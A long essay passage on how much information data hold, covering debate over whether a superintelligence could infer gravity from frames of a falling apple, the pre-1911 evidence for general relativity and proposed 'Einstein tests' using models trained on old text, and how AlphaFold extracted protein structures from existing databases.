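titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky's passage is wrong or at least misleading. He concedes that a first picture would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turned slightly between two pictures, the marks near its middle would shift more than those near its edge, and an AI might conclude that it was looking at a solid object in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly. Once the AI is fairly sure that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

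He then argues that falling apples would count against Newton's theory. Two apples dropped side by side fall together and don't visibly approach each other, which is odd if masses attract. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

6.67 × 10^(−11) × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons.

Dividing the attraction between the apples by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^(−11) metres per second squared, so each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. titotal gets a tenth of a nanometre because he uses nearly the same number for the acceleration as for the force, apparently forgetting to divide by the mass. He also says the apples would collide after five days in empty space, but it would take about 30 hours. The AI still couldn't detect the movement, because 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. By his estimate, a gentle breeze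 pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times the attraction. To detect such a force between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and a closed case to keep out draughts.

To explain the fall by Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that something about 10^25 times as massive as an apple lies outside the picture. titotal notes that the ground might instead exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Even if the AI guessed that masses attract, he adds, it could not learn from the frames that the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

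Some readers thought he was too hard on the AI. One replied that a mind with the idea of attraction between masses could easily imagine a planet, since there is no reason to think the world ends at the edge of the picture. Another noted that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point thins out over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. Both are reasonable points about the AI's prior, but neither adds to the evidence in the frames.

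### Thinking of a law and believing it

Yudkowsky's sentence can mean that a superintelligence would think of relativity, or that it would have reason to believe the theory. titotal attacks the second claim. He takes the passage to mean that Newton's law would rank near the top of the AI's list of hypotheses after three frames, and that a frame of an apple and one of grass would give relativity a fairly high probability. He acknowledges the other reading but sets it aside, since a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations.

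Yudkowsky's remark that relativity might not be the dominant hypothesis fits the claim about thinking better. He also points out that Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it. Mathematicians had therefore reached an essential part of relativity without a new observation of gravity, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same.

This claim is plausible, but it depends little on the apple. Solomonoff's method includes every computable law before the first frame arrives. A real machine could examine only some of them, and seeing an object speed up would give it a reason to examine theories of gravity. But its ranking of relativity against Newton's theory would then depend almost entirely on its prior.

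Commenters on titotal's post argued about that prior. One suggested that relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, to a mind as familiar with curved geometry as people are with flat space. Einstein's equations take only a few symbols to write, however hard they are to solve. titotal answered that Newton's law takes even fewer. He accepted that relativity could be the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but three pictures of an apple don't provide that knowledge. If the commenter is right, *L* is negative and relativity starts ahead, but that lead comes from the prior and not from the frames. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

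There is also a much simpler alternative to both theories, the rule that things near the ground speed up at a fixed rate. titotal said he would use this rule if he had to simulate an apple falling in a room, because nobody could see the difference. A deeper law is worth its extra length only when it explains many different things, such as apples, tides and the Moon.

Other commenters looked for those things elsewhere in the picture. Under the original story, one listed what he could think of in five minutes, including the density of the air, the structure of the camera and the colours its makers can see. Another objected that the AI would need a great deal of prior knowledge to make such deductions. The density of the air is a poor example, since air resistance holds the apple back by only about a thousandth of a pixel over three frames. Someone else hoped to recover the spectrum of the light,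 but an ordinary camera records only three numbers for each pixel.

A more interesting suggestion is that the apple's existence is itself evidence about physics. Apples depend on chemistry, which could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, so an AI that could work out which simple laws lead to planets, life and cameras might rule out purely Newtonian physics after one picture. *That Alien Message* describes a similar procedure, in which a reasoner with infinite computing power simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those that contain an Earth.

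titotal had prepared an answer to this. He had shown his readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, and later revealed that both were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. A picture of an apple doesn't prove that there was an apple. One reader replied that somebody must still have made the picture, and that most possible laws of physics would not produce anybody to make it. That seems right, and it means that a single picture could in principle carry some evidence about the laws of the maker's world. Using the evidence would take a staggering amount of computing.

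### Whether the computing runs out first

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done research at Amazon and Google Brain, assumes for the sake of argument that three pictures of an apple contain enough information to discover gravity, but doubts that any superintelligence could do it. It argues that inference proceeds in steps, and that getting from no knowledge to the law of gravity must take some minimum number of them. A reasoner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge that it gained earlier or that was built into it. On this view, a superintelligence that starts out knowing nothing is impossible. The pictures would then be like 40 letters of text encrypted with a 128-bit key, which determine the message even though nobody can decrypt it.

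The essay's main example, the travelling salesman problem, is weaker than it looks. The problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains the answer, but 200 cities have about 10^372 possible routes. Good programs don't try them all. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and proved it was the shortest, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. The author admits that the comparison with physics is loose and that the number of steps needed to infer gravity might be small.

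The argument is stronger against a search as broad as Solomonoff's. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, far too many for any physical computer to try. A program that predicts the pixels must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and one commenter on titotal's post pointed out that these descriptions would be much longer than the laws of physics. Another guessed that all of it might fit into about a megabyte, so a gigabyte of varied video might be enough for an ideal reasoner. Nobody has tested either estimate. A third commenter doubted that a machine with limited computing power could infer quantum theory, because ordinary computers cannot accurately simulate most quantum systems in a reasonable time.

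LessWrong readers tried a small version of the story in June 2022. *Contest: An Alien Message* gave them a binary file, supposedly e-mailed by a friend at NASA, and two weeks to work out what had produced it. They solved it in two days. According to the organiser's *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the file came from a short program that kept a queue of numbers. The program took numbers from the front, turned a pair *x* and *y* into *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*, and put these at the back. If a number was larger than 2 in absolute value, the program halved it and returned it to the queue. The file listed every number that passed through the queue.

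The organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a standard number format that many readers already knew, and it recorded everything the program did. Three frames of an apple, by contrast, provide only a few measurements of a vastly larger system. The organiser also noted that it would be easy to make such a puzzle almost impossible by filling the file with the output of a cryptographic random number generator.

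The AI in Yudkowsky's claim only watches. One commenter on the story thought it would have to drop a rock and compare it with one it had not dropped. An AI that could choose what to look at would do better to study the sky than the apple. titotal allows for this by excluding videos that happen to have astronomical data in the background. The observations that separated relativity from Newton's theory came from telescopes. Astronomers had noticed one of them, a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, decades before Einstein accounted for it.

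## Rediscovering relativity from the evidence available before Einstein

Three frames of an apple contain almost nothing that could distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory. The physicists of 1911 had far more evidence, including two centuries of astronomical records. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915. If the evidence he relied on was already in print four years earlier, a better reasoner could have found the theory before him without any new measurement. Some AI researchers now want to test whether a machine could do this.

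### What physicists knew in 1911

Mass plays two roles in Newton's theory. An object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling object therefore has

acceleration = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × *g*,

where *g* is the same for everything in that place. Newton's theory would still make sense if the ratio differed between gold and wood, but it doesn't differ. According to Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, Newton confirmed this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later reached one part in a billion. Eötvös hung two materials from the ends of a rod on a thin fibre. The Earth's gravity pulls on each one's gravitational mass, while the Earth's rotation throws each one outwards in proportion to its inertial mass, so a difference between the materials would have twisted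 the fibre.

The strength of this evidence for general relativity depends on what a Newtonian expected. Someone who thought the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass might vary by up to 1% between materials should have given a match this close about one chance in ten million. General relativity requires the match, so the evidence favors it over that view by about 23 bits. But a Newtonian who adds the equality of the two masses as an extra rule predicts the same result, and the evidence then favors neither theory.

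Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, gave physicists another reason to doubt Newton. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found nothing. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to make it undetectable. Einstein's theory did without the ether, but it predicts the same result as Lorentz's finished theory for every such experiment, so physicists had to choose between them on grounds such as simplicity.

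Special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly. If the Sun vanished, Newton's theory predicts that the Earth would leave its orbit at once, eight minutes before the Sun's last light arrived. Anyone who accepted special relativity therefore needed a new theory of gravity, regardless of what astronomers had measured.

Astronomers had already measured a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but about 43 arcseconds a century remained unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Urbain Le Verrier reported the anomaly in 1859, and some astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because Le Verrier had predicted Neptune from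 similar discrepancies in the orbit of Uranus.

According to general relativity, the perihelion advances on each orbit by an extra

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)) radians,

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the ellipse and *e* a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1 arcseconds an orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Physicists knew every number in the formula in 1911, and the theory leaves nothing to adjust.

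Other theories gave other answers:

| Theory | Extra advance, in arcseconds a century |
|---|---|
| Newton, with the known planets only | 0 |
| Newton, with unseen matter near the Sun | any amount |
| Gunnar Nordström's theory (1913) | −7 |
| Einstein and Marcel Grossmann's draft theory (1913) | 18 |
| General relativity (1915) | 43 |

Nordström's theory agrees with special relativity and with the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, so those two facts did not single out Einstein's theory. Mercury's orbit rules out Nordström's. Einstein took the unexplained part of Mercury's precession to be 45 arcseconds per century, plus or minus 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, this measurement favors general relativity over Newton's theory with the known planets by more than 50 bits. Unseen matter is a much stronger rival. If it could have produced any value between −100 and 100 with equal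 probability, the measurement is only about 15 times more probable under general relativity, or just under four bits.

### Whether that was enough

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* claims that Einstein's theory was "clearly correct" before anyone tested it on new data, because it already explained Mercury's orbit. It describes counting only new observations as a crutch for a civilisation that suffers from hindsight bias and cheating. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives more weight to predictions. The article, by a theoretical physicist, calls the Mercury result a very good "postdiction" but adds that physicists still wanted a real prediction.

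A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when anyone collected the data, but the data are weaker evidence for a theory if the theorist chose it because it fitted them. Someone who tried eight unrelated theories and kept the one that matched Mercury's orbit would have to subtract about three bits from the evidence for it. Einstein abandoned his 1913 theory partly because it failed to match Mercury's orbit, so physicists had some reason to be cautious when his later theory matched it.

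But Einstein also had few alternatives to try. David Lovelock proved in 1971 that if gravity is only the curvature of four-dimensional space-time, and its equations conserve energy and involve no derivatives beyond the second, they must be Einstein's, apart from the strength of gravity and one other constant. A reasoner who saw in 1915 how few equations were possible could reasonably have trusted Einstein's once they explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Decades of failed searches for Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain that anomaly, would have helped too. But most of the reasoner's confidence would have come from prior assumptions about gravity rather than from these observations.

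The new prediction was that starlight passing the Sun's edge would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate. Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and their colleagues photographed the stars around the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919. One telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave 1.98 arcseconds, and another on the island of Príncipe gave 1.61. A third, also at Sobral, gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure. The astronomers set that result aside because the Sun's heat seemed to have spoiled the telescope's focus.

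Discover's *Testing the Limit of Einstein's Theories* calls these measurements "equivocal at best" and describes Mercury's orbit as the one unequivocal confirmation in Einstein's lifetime. But in 1979 the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the rejected plates with modern equipment and got about 1.55 arcseconds. The plates therefore contained better evidence than anyone extracted from them in 1919.

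Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives the wait for this test as eight years. That is right counting from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending, but that figure was half the correct one. Erwin Freundlich led an expedition to the Crimea to check it during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and Russia interned him. A good photograph would probably have contradicted Einstein's figure, showing him that something was missing from his theory more than a year before he finished it.

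The supplement also suggests quicker tests, such as comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground, which would take less than a day. The difference for a GPS satellite is about 38 millionths of a second a day, which an atomic clock can easily measure, but physicists in 1915 had neither satellites nor atomic clocks.

### Where the idea came from

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too little data for a machine that learns from patterns. He distinguishes induction, which finds a rule in many examples, from deduction, which works out what follows from a rule, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. Most machine learning is induction, in which a program makes predictions, compares them with the data and changes itself to reduce the error. Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce, and Zahavy argues that such a program might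 well have accounted for the one anomaly with Vulcan.

On Zahavy's account, the decisive step was abduction. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. Any objects the physicist released would seem to fall at the same rate, because the floor would be accelerating toward them. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, which explains why the two kinds of mass are equal. Zahavy thinks large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text, cannot take this step because they lack physical experience. He hopes that systems able to act inside simulated worlds could. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he thinks LLMs can manage a simpler kind of abduction, choosing the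 best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms.

He also concedes that an LLM given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. In 1913 Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but he and Einstein wrongly concluded that they did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mistake delayed them by two years. Recent models look well suited to catching such errors. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a world-class expert most of a day. The physicists grading the answers at first marked some correct ones wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. The problems required known methods, though, not new principles.

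Zahavy's argument concerns reasoning, since Einstein had no measurements that his colleagues lacked. Physicists also had two warning signs besides prediction errors, the conflict between Newtonian gravity and special relativity and the unexplained equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Zahavy accepts that an AI could spot such a contradiction. One could add that a program searching for short descriptions would favor a theory with one kind of mass instead of two. Zahavy replies that Einstein worked through years of more complicated, mistaken equations before he found a simple one. That is a good reason to think the search was hard, but in cryptographic terms the difficulty is a computational limit, not an information limit. Nobody has tested whether the search requires bodily experience.

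A related worry is that AI may become very good at prediction without producing theories. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, observe that the best-known recent AI contributions to physics are accurate predictors that give no clear theoretical understanding. A predictor could have matched Mercury's position by adding 43 arcseconds a century to the planet's tables, but that correction would not have revealed that starlight bends.

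*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) extends Zahavy's argument to Max Planck, who introduced the quantum of energy in 1900. It argues that Planck abandoned classical physics because it predicted infinite radiated energy, not because statistical evidence had built up against it. But Planck found his radiation formula in October 1900, just after Heinrich Rubens told him about new measurements at long wavelengths that the accepted formula did not fit. Quantum theory, the other great revolution in physics of that period, therefore started from new data, and relativity may be an unusual case.

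### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article on the proposal, reports Elon Musk's objection that Einstein was an extreme exception, so passing would show superintelligence rather than general human-level ability. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, had suggested a similar test in 2025, using recent discoveries that a model could not yet know about.

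Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in a 1907 review article and returned to it in his 1911 paper on light. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore already have the idea that Zahavy thinks no LLM could produce. It would still need to come up with curved space-time and find the equations, but Zahavy thinks an LLM might manage most of that. Testing whether a model could come up with the equivalence itself would require a cutoff of 1906.

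*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller protocol. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen and assembles only the knowledge that preceded it. The testers explain the unsolved problems of the time, and the system works until it claims success, gives a wrong answer or gives up. To pass, it must produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

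The system may also ask for experiments. If scientists of the period had the data or could have obtained them, the testers provide them. If not, the system can design its own experiment, and the testers must have it carried out. Unlike Hassabis's test, this one allows new evidence. An AI that asked for eclipse photographs in 1912 could have learned that Einstein's first figure for the bending of starlight was wrong.

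Benrimoh and colleagues warn that the testers' explanation could steer the system towards the answer. For example, if physicists in 1911 had a list of 1,000 open puzzles, telling the system which two mattered for gravity would supply about 19 bits of information, several times what Mercury's orbit provides against unseen matter as the cause of its anomaly. Benrimoh and colleagues leave the technical details open and acknowledge that keeping later knowledge out of the training data would be very difficult.

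### Models trained on old text

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that asking a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier training cutoff does not reliably remove what it learned later. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old documents.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | What the text could contain about relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | Nothing |
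| GPT-1905 | 3.3 billion | 1905 | Lorentz's early work |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | Special relativity and the equivalence of gravity and acceleration |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | The finished theory and the 1919 eclipse |

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old text, followed by physics books from before 1900. He then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to train it on contradictions between old physics and later findings. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla showed the model evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked it to reason about why nineteenth-century physics could not explain that evidence. That version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The score is weak evidence about whether a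 model can make discoveries, because Hla knew which observations had led to new physics and trained the model to discuss them. These observations also concern quantum theory and radioactivity, not gravity.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data proved difficult. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, so Hla built another version without it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, points out that GPT-1900 also learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern LLM had written freely. TypewriterLM's training answers came from historical sources instead.

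talkie is much larger. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents. They quote Hassabis's question about 1911, but their model's text is too recent to answer it. They tested it on something else that the authors of its texts could not have known, the programming language Python. The model saw a few example programs and got 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In one success it saw a program that shifts every letter five places forward and wrote the program that undoes this, which took changing a plus sign to a minus.

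Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text, and it did better than talkie on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered halved the gap. Errors in transcribing scanned books explain part of talkie's disadvantage. The team found that a model trained on old books transcribed by ordinary text-recognition software learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better recognition software exists, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

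Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie learned some facts from after its cutoff, including the existence of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern LLMs also judged its answers during later training.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found a related weakness when they tested how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text were best at judging which answers were likely for the period, but could not match commercial models at writing answers.

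### How to read a failure or a success

A failure by one of these models would be weak evidence that the clues to relativity were insufficient, because a model with three billion parameters would very probably fail even if they were sufficient. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had. Levine and colleagues estimate that the old text available could grow to well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but stopping at 1911 would leave less. English text is also a poor source for this theory, since Einstein wrote in German and the mathematics of curved space that he needed was mostly in German, French and Italian.

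If a model succeeded, the testers would first have to show that it had worked out Einstein's field equations rather than picked them up from a leak. The equations fit on one line, so a single modern footnote in a misdated book could give them away. The prompts would matter too, because they could point the model to the relevant data. Early discovery programs such as BACON, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats as the start of automated equation discovery, received the relevant data from their makers and searched for a formula that fitted. The paper separates equations that only summarise regularities, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion did, from those that explain them. A model that produced only the figure of 43 arcseconds per century for the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit would have summarised the drift without explaining it.

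One way to use stronger models is to test them on recent work. *Reconstruction* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives an AI a paper's anonymised bibliography, and no later work, and asks it to propose the paper's idea. Another AI then judges blind whether the proposal matches. This method needs no old text, but the ideas in most papers are much easier to come up with than general relativity was.

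If a model found general relativity without hints or leaked knowledge of later physics, this would show that the old evidence was enough to suggest the theory and that a feasible computation could extract it. It would strongly support the claim that people leave information unused in data they already have. But the testers would have chosen the problem knowing that Einstein had solved it with the same evidence, so the result would not show how many of today's open problems can be solved with existing evidence.

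Relativity also contains a question limited by measurement. Lovelock's proof leaves one constant undetermined, the cosmological constant, which affects how the universe expands. Einstein gave it a value in 1917 to keep the universe the same size. In 1998 astronomers studying exploding stars found that the expansion is speeding up, which points to a small positive value. Nobody could have worked out that number from the observations available in 1911, even with the right equations. Some current theories of quantum gravity may be in a similar position. RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* describes one, developed by a physicist at OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra, that still lacks a measurable prediction to distinguish it from its rivals.

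## Predicting the shapes of proteins

The observations that pointed to relativity were already in print by 1911, but biologists who wanted to know a protein's shape usually had no such observations to work from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in the protein.

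For decades researchers measured these shapes one protein at a time. In X-ray crystallography, they crystallize copies of a protein, fire X-rays through the crystal and work out where the atoms are from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze the copies in a thin layer of ice and combine many faint electron-microscope images. A single structure took months to years of painstaking work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

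Researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free archive founded in 1971. RCSB PDB, the American organisation that helps to run the archive, estimates in *Impact* that regenerating a structure would cost $100,000 on average, and the whole archive more than $20 billion. By 2021 the archive covered about 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the sequences of billions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, the measured structures covered only 17% of the amino acids.

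### Why the sequence should be enough

Christian Anfinsen gave the main reason to think that these measurements might be unnecessary. Around 1960 he and his colleagues took ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids, and used chemicals to unfold it and break the four links that held it in shape. The enzyme stopped working. When they removed the chemicals, the chain folded up again and recovered nearly all its activity. Eight amino acids form the four links, and eight can pair off in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, so random pairing would have restored only about 1% of it. Nothing else in the test tube could have guided the chain, so the sequence itself must determine the shape, at least for proteins like this one. (Some proteins need help from others, or fold only when they meet a partner.)

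Cyrus Levinthal explained in 1969 why nobody could find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take more than 10^27 years, yet real proteins often fold in less than a second. They can do this because some partial folds are more stable than others and guide how the rest of the chain folds.

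A computer could imitate this process by simulating the forces between atoms. Jumper and colleagues write that such simulations had proved very hard even for moderate-sized proteins, because they need too much computing and the physics is difficult to model accurately. Finding a protein's shape was therefore limited mainly by computation, and biologists measured shapes because they could not calculate them.

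### The two stores of measurements

AlphaFold 2 avoided most of the physics by using existing measurements. It used the structures in the PDB and the clues about shape in the sequences of related proteins from many species.

Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless a second mutation makes the other one positive. Related proteins will therefore tend to have opposite charges at those two places. The first version of AlphaFold, in 2018, already relied on such correlated mutations, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains.

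A made-up example shows how many relatives this takes. Suppose each of the two places is positively charged in half the family and negatively charged in the other half. If the places mutated independently, they would have opposite charges in half of the relatives. Suppose they have opposite charges in 90% of relatives if they touch. Each relative then gives an average of about 0.53 bits of evidence for the contact. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of places, and picking out one pair takes about 12.3 bits, so about 23 relatives would be enough. Real signals are often weaker, and relatives also share mutations because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Earlier methods often needed hundreds or thousands of sequences.

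AlphaFold 2 keeps one table of the sequences of related proteins, with corresponding amino acids in the same column, and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Its 48 processing blocks pass information back and forth between the tables. They also compare the three pairs formed by any three amino acids, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A final stage places each amino acid in space, and the network feeds its answer back in for further rounds of correction.

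DeepMind trained the network on structures the PDB had released by the end of April 2018. One of its sequence collections held 2.2 billion sequences, in about 66 million families, and drew partly on DNA collected from soil and seawater. DeepMind also had a trained network predict the shapes of about 350,000 sequences, then trained a new network on the confident predictions together with the measured structures. The new network was considerably more accurate, even though the added training data came from sequences already in the databases and required no new measurements of shape.

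In 2020, AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On 3,144 later structures with no close relative in the training set, the median error was 1.46 ångströms.

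Memorisation cannot easily explain these results. In another check, *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compared AlphaFold's models and crystal structures with nuclear magnetic resonance data, which come from proteins in solution instead of in crystals. For about half of the small proteins examined, AlphaFold's model fitted the data slightly better than the crystal structure did.

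### How much of the success was data

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 from scratch, matched its accuracy, and then retrained their version on small parts of the PDB. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1 by how well the distances between nearby amino acids matched measured distances.

| Training structures | Length of training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| About 132,000 protein chains | Full | 0.90 |
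| About 132,000 | Short | 0.83 |
| 10,000 at random (7.6%) | Short | 0.81 |
| 1,000 at random (0.76%) | Short | 0.64 |
| 2,000, from 5% of the known fold types | Short | 0.57 |

The first AlphaFold, which learned from more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2's design is about a hundred times more data-efficient. The comparison is rough because the two systems faced different test proteins, but the improvement is clearly very large. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released before the 2018 contest began. So when the first AlphaFold competed, biologists already had the structures they needed but lacked a better way to use them. This strongly supports the claim that existing data hold more information than anyone has extracted.

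The variety of the training proteins mattered more than their number. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. But even models trained on almost no examples of one of the two main building blocks of proteins, the helix and the flat sheet, scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain both.

The experiment has two important limits. The training runs were too short for the models to learn rarer structural details or to gain a fully trained model's rough ability to tell which shapes are physically stable. More importantly, Ahdritz and colleagues removed structures from the training data but kept all the related sequences. They point out that these sequences already carry a lot of information about shape, since earlier programs had predicted structures from correlated mutations without learning from any measured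 structure.

Even a brilliant team probably could not have built AlphaFold in 1999, although the PDB held 10,000 structures by then. Those structures were less varied than a random sample of today's archive, and biologists had very few sequences to compare. Computers were also far too slow. OpenFold needs about 1,500 hours on a modern graphics chip to reach 90% of its final accuracy. Sequences and computing power were probably scarcer than structures.

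### Proteins with few relatives

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. The cause is similar to the reason a coded message shorter than its unicity distance can't be deciphered reliably, which is that too many wrong readings make sense. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence collections from the system, its average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins were hardly affected, but a few lost more than 20 points.

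Antibodies pose a related problem because an antibody adapts to its target within one person's body over a few weeks, so the two molecules have no long history of joint mutations. According to a March 2026 press release on Business Wire, the consortium behind OpenFold still considers predicting how antibodies bind a challenging frontier.

More computing may help here. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, says its system IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 on 334 difficult antibody targets. The company does not attribute the gain to any one cause. Scientific American reports that Isomorphic's technical paper gives little insight into how to get similar results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from private data.

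### Moving proteins and mutations

Many proteins switch between shapes as they work. Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 without the alternative shapes to test whether its design could predict a second shape it had never seen. The retrained version got 57% of them right, according to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. Most successes involved small or moderate movements, and it consistently failed on proteins that refold into a very different structure. The original AlphaFold 2 had predicted some of those, and Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, trace some of these successes to its training data.

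Biologists also want to know how much time a protein spends in each shape. If one shape has less energy than another by *E* kilocalories per mole, the ratio of the time spent in them at body temperature is about

10^(*E* / 1.4).

With a difference of 1.4, the protein spends about 91% of its time in the more stable shape. A model that wrongly predicts no difference will give 50%, even though an error of 1.4 is only about the contribution of one weak hydrogen bond. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) reports that a model with high structural accuracy still got these proportions wrong in nearly every case. Most structures in the PDB show one shape of a protein and don't record how often it takes that shape.

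A mutation that changes one amino acid out of several hundred barely alters the list of related proteins, so the predicted shape barely changes. In sickle-cell disease, a single changed amino acid makes haemoglobin molecules clump together. Each molecule keeps almost the same shape, so even a perfect prediction of that shape would not by itself reveal the disease.

### How tightly a drug binds

Since 2024, researchers have extended the approach to proteins bound to small molecules that might serve as drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts where such a molecule sits on the protein. Boltz-2 and Nesso-1 also predict how strongly it binds. Binding strength follows the same formula, so an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes a drug appear to bind ten times more strongly or weakly than it does.

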